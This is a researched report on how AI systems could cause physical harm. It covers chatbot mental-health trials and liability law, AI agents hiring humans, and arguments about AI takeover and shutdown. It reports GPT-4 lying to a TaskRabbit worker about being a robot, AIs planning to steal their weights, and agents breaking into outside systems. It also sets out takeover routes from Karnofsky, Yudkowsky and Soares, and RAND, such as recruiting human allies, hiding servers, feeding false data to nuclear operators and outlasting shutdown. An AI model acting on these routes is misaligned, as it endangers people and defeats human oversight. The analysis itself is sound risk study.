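A 10 per cent effect on these deaths would be hard to detect from a single day when ChatGPT stopped working, if researchers treated it as a natural experiment like the Facebook outages in Germany. Only about 200 of these deaths would be expected that day, so the effect would be 20 deaths, and chance alone would typically move the number by about 14. Researchers would do better to compare longer periods before and after a change in the model, preferably with OpenAI's own data on who was using it.

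### Trials of therapy chatbots and studies of harm

The evidence that chatbots can help is better for those built for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Michael Heinz and colleagues, 2025) covered 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks while the others were on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by fewer than 3 on the waiting list.

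An earlier trial, in 2017, gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a chatbot with mostly pre-written replies, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Woebot group.

Neither trial reproduced the conditions of the conversations in the lawsuits. Heinz and colleagues excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic. Staff read Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times because they were worried about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, since the people on it get no attention. The trials show that a specialised chatbot can relieve symptoms under supervision, which is a good reason not to ban all such software.

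General-purpose chatbots have a more mixed record. In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways, including by text and by voice, for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

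In OpenAI's own tests, the share of acceptable replies rose after an October 2025 update from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide and self-harm and from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company deliberately chose difficult cases and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The remaining 9 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad reply each week. The tests also measure only replies, and no published trial shows whether the new ones led to fewer suicides.

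### How the law treats harm done through words

Someone hurt by a defective product can usually claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts have been reluctant to apply this rule, called strict liability, to ideas. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had trusted a published guide to wild mushrooms and then needed liver transplants. The judges decided that the book's contents were not a product. However, they compared aeronautical charts to a compass and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

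Character.AI argued that strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. Conway ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with people is harder to classify, because its makers produced it through training but users encounter it only as words. It seems reasonable to call the habit a design choice, since it appears across millions of conversations on all subjects.

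Companies have also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech bars such claims, as it has barred many against films, games and songs. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory. No higher court reviewed her ruling because the case settled, and other judges do not have to follow it.

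Even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, the law may not protect it. Law professor Mary Anne Franks points out in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some states make it a crime to tell somebody to kill themselves. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court rejected her free-speech defence. Chatbot cases differ from Carter's, however, because a chatbot cannot stand trial and its makers did not write or read its messages.

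Causation may be the hardest thing for the families to prove. Courts have often treated a suicide or a murder as an independent decision that relieves others of liability, unless those others could have foreseen it. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if the families can prove that employees recognised the danger. The claim that a decision was independent is also less convincing when a chatbot spent months reinforcing the delusion behind it.

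In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. A state that can prove the company misled customers may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The harm it covers includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a diagnosed depression or psychosis could qualify, but distress alone would not.

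According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, which leaves chatbots in much the same position as Conway's ruling does. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim by an Austrian newspaper reader whose skin had reacted badly to a home remedy. The column gave the treatment time in hours instead of minutes, but the court decided that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice would have to show that the software was defective, for example because its safeguards fail in long conversations, and not just that the advice was wrong.

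The directive will give claimants some help with proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume that a defect caused the harm if technical or scientific complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules could help a family that cannot see how a model works. But much of the difficulty in these cases is knowing what a troubled person would have done without the chatbot, and judges may decide that this does not count as technical or scientific complexity.

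## Hiring and directing people to do physical work

The people in the chatbot lawsuits mostly brought their own troubles or plans to the conversation, but a program can also start with a task it cannot do and look for a person to do it. A program that can send messages and spend money can get somebody to move a box, photograph a building or set fire to one, by asking, paying or deceiving them. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, compares this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The mechanism is similar, but a program usually has to start with strangers, whereas those bosses had associates who already knew and feared them.

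### What the program needs

To hire a stranger, a program needs an account on a website where people look for work. These websites can require identification or use puzzles meant to keep programs out, but neither helps much if a person has already opened the account and given the program the password.

Software also needs money to hire people. Banks and card companies check who their customers are, so the money normally belongs to a person or firm that can limit it or cut it off. Doing so is harder when an agent holds its own cryptocurrency.

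The request then has to be plausible. Workers turn down jobs that pay badly or sound illegal, and many are suspicious of employers they cannot see. Moneywise reports that a man who took a job at an AI-run shop in San Francisco had been wary because of AI scams.

Finally, the program has to find out whether the worker did the job. A human employer can go and look, but a program may have to rely on a photograph, which could be old or faked, or pay another stranger to check. Failure at any of these points can end the attempt, though the program can easily try again with somebody else.

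### The worker who solved a puzzle for GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs are visual puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The model had claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. The story became a standard example of an AI manipulating someone into helping it.

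*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, which ran the test, shows how much help the model had. The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. They also gave it the idea of hiring somebody by telling it to get a person to open an account with a puzzle-solving service. The model could not use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the results in text.

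The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it got another puzzle and planned to pass it to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher deleted that plan and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles. The model then sent the worker a picture of the puzzle and entered the worker's answer, but the website showed another puzzle.

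The worker then asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide this and make up an excuse. The published transcript contains no instruction to lie about being a robot. The model gave its excuse, then sent a picture of the second puzzle. The worker sent the answer, and the model left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip, but by then the puzzle had timed out.

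The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 would deceive a worker to finish a task, but not that it could have hired anyone without help. The worker asked the right question but had no way to check the answer.

### A party, a shop and a café

AI agents have since needed less help. In 2025 the AI Village, a project that lets AI agents pursue goals in public, asked four of them to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the agents got lost in searches for a venue and made up a list of 93 email addresses. They also made slides and a website, recruited a host and announced a time. Twenty-three people came on 18 June, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

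The host, Larissa Schiavo, describes an event that depended heavily on her. She went to a flat part of a San Francisco park without confirmation of the location, and brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection. The agents sent her the slides at 6:08 p.m., 22 minutes before she was due there, along with a QR code that did not work. The first people to arrive were mostly her acquaintances. The agents caused the gathering, since nobody would have been there without them, but they relied on the goodwill of people curious to see an AI succeed. Strangers might be less willing to help with a dull or risky task.

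Paid staff are a better test of whether software can direct physical work. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and a credit card. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants with the camera off and hired two full-time workers. Humans signed the lease, and Moneywise reports that they still approve significant purchases. According to Fortune (2026), the two workers are legally employed by Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions that Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and ordered large quantities of things the shop did not need.

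The company's café in Stockholm shows how staff can stop a harmful instruction. Its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that the staff began displaying Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The baristas knew the danger of heating eggs in the oven, but they might not have caught an error about something unfamiliar, such as a cleaning chemical.

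People can also manipulate an AI manager, and the workers it directs may learn to do so. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and reporters quickly manipulated it.

### The Halloween parade that nobody organised

On 31 October 2024, a crowd gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist. In *Thousands go to fake AI-invented Dublin Halloween parade*, Walfisz (2024) blamed a website in Pakistan that published AI-generated news. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the parade as a case of a language model bringing out hundreds of people "without even trying".

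The website's owner gave a different account. He told The Irish Times (2024) that a member of his team had found details of an earlier parade, assumed it would happen again and in effect copied them from another site. BBC News' *Website owner says Dublin Halloween parade listing a 'mistake'* gives much the same explanation. The Irish Post reports that the owner said AI did 10 or 20 per cent of the work and human writers did the rest.

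Nobody seems to have checked this independently, and the owner had reasons to play down both AI and any intention to deceive. But an outdated listing is enough to explain the mistake, even if no AI invented anything. The parade is best treated as a human error that AI may have helped to write up, so it is weak evidence that AI can draw a crowd. Software helped the error spread, because the site ranked high in Google's results for Halloween. The authorities knew of no parade, so no police or stewards were waiting on the route. Police asked people to disperse safely, and the harm was limited to a wasted evening.

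### How much hiring the marketplaces do

RentAHuman, a website for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. Agents can connect to it directly, search for workers and post jobs. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. heise online's *Rent a human* also gives the site's figure of more than 500,000 registered people, and notes that humans post jobs there too.

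Far less work was on offer. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected every listing visible on 20 February and found 303. These had places for 12,049 workers, because one job could take hundreds of people. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place.

The paper's figures for how many places were filled are inconsistent, but they imply between about 100 and 300. Even 300 would be fewer than one for every 1,500 people registered. The paper's claim that 97.4 per cent of listings were at least partly filled cannot be right, because its table shows only 85 of the 303 as assigned, partly filled or completed.

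Software posted 99 of the 303 listings. Some of these may have come from people using automated tools, and some agents may have posted through the ordinary website, so the number of listings from AI agents could be higher or lower. One agent requested delivery of a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 p.m. Another wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

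By 31 May there were more listings. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) counted 980 on RentAHuman, one on a rival site and none on a third. Of these 981 listings, 531 had already been cancelled. Removing advertisements and other posts that did not offer a task left 779, of which 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer. Only 20 display names accounted for those 72 listings, and 54 of the 72 listings required physical action.

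YeckehZaare mainly studied how workers must prove that they have finished a job. Of the 779 listings, 37 per cent required a photograph and 31 per cent required some proof of identity. In February, one automated system posted jobs for people to telephone a public library and send the library's answers to an address where software collected them. A program can therefore receive a report without a human employer reading it, though it still relies on the caller to report accurately.

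Neither study shows how many jobs people completed or whether they were paid. One of the researchers on the February study applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Getting work for free this way makes hiring even cheaper, though workers may soon stop applying.

Mehta and Deshkumar classified about one in six listings as a security concern, including jobs to create fake accounts and to impersonate people in job interviews. Violence was not one of their six categories. The most worrying job for physical safety was to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person.

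Seven simple screening rules flagged 51 of the suspicious listings and only one harmless listing. This result overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings. It still suggests that the site could have stopped the crudest abuse with little effort.

### People hired online for arson and sabotage

None of those jobs required the worker to hurt anybody. Most people would refuse a job that did, but some accept, even from an employer they know only through text messages. The best evidence comes from Europe, where courts have convicted people of attacks that humans arranged online.

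On 20 March 2024 a fire did about £1 million of damage to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, used by a business that sent supplies to Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old from Leicestershire, had arranged for other men to set the fire on behalf of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, after exchanging messages with a contact online. Police traced a car using security-camera footage and found the plans in messages on the men's phones. In October 2025 a London judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and five others to between seven and 12 years.

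A month later, a Lithuanian court sentenced a Ukrainian to three years and four months for an arson attack on an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024, when he was 17. Prosecutors said his recruiters had promised him €10,000 and a used car. Police had caught him within days, on his way to Latvia.

Nobody died in either fire, but a similar plot could have killed many people. In July 2024 parcels caught fire at freight depots in Germany, Poland and Britain. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service later said the parcel in Leipzig could have brought down an aircraft if it had ignited in flight. In September 2025 Lithuanian prosecutors said they had identified 15 suspects, and linked the plot to Russian military intelligence.

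Criminal gangs also use the internet to hire people for shootings and murders. Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a task force against this trade in April 2025 and reported 193 arrests in its first six months.

These cases show that someone can hire strangers to commit violence without showing their face or speaking. An AI could write the same messages, but it would still need money and willing recruits, which the organisations behind these attacks already had. The recruits were often careless amateurs who left plenty of evidence, although court cases over-represent those who got caught.

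Arrests probably protect the public less from a distant employer than from an ordinary gang. Long prison sentences may discourage the next recruit, but they have little effect on a handler in another country and none on a program. Martin and Mercer point out that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider recruits and directs them. An employee with keys to a chemical store would be a much more dangerous recruit than a stranger who has to break in.

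### Laboratories and factories that make things to order

Some companies will make a physical object, such as a machine part or a piece of DNA, from a customer's file. Their staff already have the equipment and skills, so the customer needs neither. Some pandemic scenarios depend on ordering from such a company. Unlike a courier carrying a sealed box, the company can examine what it is making.

DNA manufacturers use two main safeguards. They compare each order with databases of genetic sequences from dangerous organisms, and specialists review any worrying match. This screening works the same way whether a human or an AI wrote the sequence file. Manufacturers also check that the customer and the institution are real and have a legitimate reason for the order. This check requires a real customer to take responsibility for the order, and an AI agent has no legal identity of its own.

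Many of the largest manufacturers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 under an industry agreement, but buyers can still turn to companies that don't screen. Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A US framework issued in 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised version within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

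The law is stricter about some other goods. EU rules that have applied since 2021 restrict the sale of chemicals that people could use to make explosives and require sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. EU and US export laws require licences for listed equipment with military uses, and exporters must consider who will use it and for what. These duties fall on the seller, so they apply even when nobody can tell who or what placed the order.

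### When the worker does not know the purpose

In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon after. Both said they had thought it was a prank for a video. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one, the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and both were free by May 2019. Several North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the day of the killing.

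English law treats a person who unknowingly carries out a crime as an "innocent agent", and whoever set them to work as the perpetrator. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies this rule to AI agents that hire people. If a user told the AI to commit the crime, the user is guilty. But if the user asked only for a legal result, such as making money, and the AI chose a criminal way to get it, Krook concludes that nobody would be criminally liable. The user and the developer did not intend a crime, the worker did not know about it, and a program cannot stand trial.

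Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds somebody clearly guilty in only one of the 20 outcomes. That count overstates the gap in criminal liability, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent itself and the law doesn't need to punish every party. As more tests reveal what their models do, developers may also find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen a crime. And a victim can often claim compensation for carelessness without proving that anyone intended the harm.

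Workers cannot always escape blame by asking no questions. Krook notes that wilful ignorance may count as knowledge. A courier who accepts ten times the usual fee to carry a sealed package, and deliberately does not ask why, has a weaker defence than one who accepts the normal rate.

To close the gap, Krook proposes holding both users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. This is reasonable for users, who choose to give an agent their money and can limit what it does, but it seems harsh on workers, who may see only one harmless part of a plan. Krook also warns that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police an incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. In the European cases, too, the people who carried out the attacks were much easier to catch than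 those who ordered them.

It can be unclear who employs the worker. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so the other party must be the developer, the account owner or the platform. Andon Labs made this clear by employing Luna's staff itself. In February, 300 of the 303 listings on RentAHuman labeled the poster as human, including all 99 that software had posted.

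Mehta and Deshkumar want to require marketplaces to disclose when an employer is a program. An honest label would have answered the TaskRabbit worker's question, but workers still wouldn't know what an errand is for. A marketplace can see all the jobs an account has posted, so it is more likely than any single worker to notice how they fit together.

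## Whether these routes could add up to a catastrophe

A program that could hire strangers, break into control systems and win people over might do much more harm by combining these abilities than by using any one of them. Some researchers think a capable enough AI could defeat humanity this way without a body. Others think it would run short of time, electricity or willing helpers, or that people would switch it off. Researchers also disagree about what "defeat" means.

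### Mass death, loss of control and extinction

Evidence that AI could cause one kind of catastrophe is not evidence that it could cause the others. A disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave governments in charge and the survivors able to rebuild. People could lose control of their future without anyone dying, by handing one decision after another to AI systems until no institution could take those decisions back. Extinction means that everyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki add irreversible collapse, in which some people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation.

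Public estimates of the chance of AI "doom" often mix up different outcomes, so two people with very different numbers may be estimating different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 per cent for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not kill everybody.

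### The argument that a body is unnecessary

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with abilities far beyond any human's. It could design better AI, hack software around the world, manipulate people and make a lot of money. It could also develop cheap weapons that would overpower armies, and avoid any plan that people might detect in time to stop. Most of this needs only a computer and a network connection, though somebody or something would have to build the weapons.

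Holden Karnofsky, who spent much of his career on ways to help people in poor countries, thinks the danger does not depend on such extraordinary abilities. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay from 2022, he argues that AIs no more capable than people could win by weight of numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trained one could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies:

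**10³⁰ calculations to train it ÷ 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run one copy = 10¹⁶ seconds**

That is about 300 million years of work for one copy, or one year of work for 300 million copies. The 300 million copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. They could then earn money, rent more computers and grow to a population of billions.

Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the central estimate in the forecast he used, and at the central estimate the company could run only 30 million copies. He points out that central estimates throughout would give more copies than his own figure, presumably because training would then take more computing power too. Even 30 million skilled workers would be a formidable group, so the argument depends less on the exact number than on its premises:

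1. An AI can do more or less anything that a person can do when working remotely from a computer. (Assumed.)
2. Hundreds of millions of copies can soon be running. (Estimated, as above.)
3. The AIs aim to overthrow humanity. (Assumed.)
4. They coordinate with one another, including the AIs that people are relying on for help. (Assumed.)
5. They can get computers and property that people cannot shut down. (Argued, with examples that Karnofsky calls speculative.)
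6. With such numbers and resources, they could overpower the world's armed forces. (Argued.)

Karnofsky is open about his assumptions. He asks readers to imagine that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that join forces against them, and he leaves the reason for other essays. His conclusion describes what would follow from such a revolt but does not estimate how likely one is. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because if AIs do not act together, people can use some of them to catch others. Karnofsky answers this objection only by assuming that the AIs do act together.

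For the fifth premise, he suggests that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. AIs could also appear to do useful work on a company's servers while working for themselves. Governments might hesitate to attack AIs that had enough weapons or allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Limiting the number of AIs might not help, because a single escaped AI could rent or hack spare servers and multiply with little competition.

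Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge, skilled population on another planet that is trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find such a population alarming, even though it would have no bodies on Earth. But it would have its own power stations and factories, while AIs would start out on machines that their opponents own, power and can disconnect. The comparison therefore assumes the independence that the fifth premise is supposed to establish.

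Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put less weight on numbers. In the online resources for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they dispute the idea that AI would first have to grow into a whole civilisation. They say the hard part with computers is solving a problem at all, and that speed and volume soon follow. A superintelligent AI, they suggest, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It might also take over robots through hacking or trickery, if companies had not already put it in charge of them. In their view, people who think of AI as trapped in a box fail to imagine it being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place.

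The number of open channels matters most if an AI can keep trying. For example, a hypothetical AI might have ten independent ways to gain a foothold, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. If it can try all ten, the chance that at least one works is about 40 per cent. If people investigate the first failure and block the other nine, the chance is 5 per cent.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

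In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

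RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People live in too many places, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

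The RAND team took engineered disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce the survivors to 4,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.5 per cent of them, and they would include the people hardest to reach. The team thought near-total lethality was probably achievable, but that communities would isolate themselves and the AI would need some way to get to them.

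Ordinary climate change would not threaten extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause this, someone would have to make that much without the rest of the world noticing. RAND said it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

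RAND found extinction very hard to bring about, but not impossible. An AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The review *Extinction of the human species* considers all causes and similarly concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

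These results are reassuring only about extinction. A disease that killed half of humanity, about 4 billion people, would not have met RAND's test. RAND also acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against the places a disease had spared. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

In one of RAND's nuclear scenarios, an AI could mislead the people who control the weapons with false messages about an enemy's intentions or false technical data. This may be the most direct way for a program without actuators to cause mass death, because the missiles and crews are already in place and the program only has to supply false information. Officials can check a warning against other sources, but they may have only minutes to do it. RAND's finding that nuclear war would leave survivors does not make this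 scenario less likely.

### Whether people could lose control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, replied to RAND that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might take control with a similarly limited show of force, or through persuasion and hired help. It could then kill the remaining people at any time and by any method, including by ordering some of them to kill the others.

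The reply identifies a gap in RAND's analysis, which considers an AI that has to work in secret against people who would resist. An AI already in control would need neither secrecy nor speed. It could have people build the robots that would replace them, and then it could survive without human maintainers.

However, the Rotterdam example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and stayed for years to enforce the surrender. Taking control first would still require physical force, because an AI without a body would need soldiers, police or robots that obeyed it. But the task would be smaller, since the AI would have to frighten or win over enough people to rule the rest, rather than find and kill everyone down to the last isolated village.

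### How quickly AI gets access to things that matter

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions and the physical world slow everything AI does. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect capabilities to keep growing but think people can prevent a catastrophe by limiting how much power AI systems get.

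Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence largely from earlier technologies. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a company can't let a car learn from crashes on public roads. One program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI that interpreted instructions too literally would fail at small tasks long before anybody trusted it with large ones.

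They call the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is zero. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions. They compare the risk to that from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter.

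Slow adoption protects people only where somebody has to decide to adopt the technology. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without the owners' consent. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the best defences are at the target. A well-protected waterworks can withstand an AI attack whether a criminal ordered it or the AI had slipped out of control, and defenders can use AI to find their own weak points first. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* agrees that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence would also stop people who misused one. That is a good reason to build them, but many waterworks still had controllers on the open internet in July 2026.

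Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large omission when assessing whether software could cause mass death, since armies already own the most destructive machines and may feel pressure from rivals to connect AI to them quickly.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intended). A later reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), makes some of the same points with different evidence. Even if AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, it might still do a great deal through everything else, such as office software, rented servers and people's bank accounts.

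The two sides make different predictions about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. AI outdid professional canvassers in the 2026 donation experiment, but only at getting people to give away part of a small bonus. The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario would have to take far greater risks. The arson cases in London and Vilnius showed that some people will do that for strangers, but a reliable workforce would be much harder to recruit than a few careless young men.

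### Electricity, chips and repair crews

AI systems also depend on physical work that people do. According to an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. RAND argues that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would stop before it could reach the survivors.

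One reader of the newsletter replied that robots would soon be able to do these jobs, and suggested banning such robots so that computers would still need people. A ban would be hard to sustain when the same robots could care for the old or repair dangerous equipment. Even if robots could replace a server, AI would still need people at first to make the chips, which takes specialised factories and long supply chains.

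A shortage of chips would weaken an AI slowly. If 5 per cent of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 per cent would still be working after ten years. A lasting power failure would stop it much sooner, once any batteries and fuel ran out. An AI that planned to outlive humanity would therefore have to secure a lasting supply of electricity before it attacked, and people might notice the preparations.

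This dependence protects well against extinction by an AI that plans ahead and needs to keep running. It does less to prevent mass death, because a faulty program, or one controlled by a murderous person, may ignore its own survival. It offers even less protection against a loss of control, since it is possible to rule people while depending on them, as landowners did with their labourers for centuries.

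### Switching it off

The most familiar answer to these risks is to switch the software off, and in many situations that works. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people can disconnect a model on known machines or withdraw its permissions. But people have to recognise the danger in time, find the machines involved and stop them without creating a worse hazard. Even then, stopping a program may not stop what it has started. For example, a crowd may already have read a message that the program sent.

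*Can't we just unplug it?* describes how the conditions could fail. An AI might gain power too fast for anyone to react, people might depend on it too heavily to turn it off, and it is unclear who "we" are or how we would agree. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress the owners' reluctance. The most powerful models run in corporate data centres and make money for their owners. Companies that observed AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) found reasons to dismiss each incident. Users may resist too. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised.

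These examples show that people hesitate when a danger seems small or distant. They are weaker evidence of how people would respond to an obvious emergency, in which a government could order a company to close its data centre. An emergency would be harder to stop if nobody recognised it until the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone in that case. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and respond.

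Shutting down the global internet would be technically difficult and would cut off services that people need to survive. An AI built to hunt the rogue one might itself escape control. Vermeer concluded that none of these options was likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, so it gives no reason to think that a rogue AI would be unstoppable in its first hours. It does give good reason not to wait until the AI has spread. Karnofsky grants that people could shut down the few areas where most of the servers are if the AIs' intentions became obvious, which is why his scenario needs a hidden headquarters. How useful an off switch is depends heavily on how early people detect a problem and whether they can tell what is causing it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a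 2025 exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found that they first needed to establish who or what was responsible.

### From separate failures to a catastrophe

The harms backed by good evidence were mostly local or brief. To cause a catastrophe, many such failures would have to happen together, spread to other services and last longer than people could cope with.

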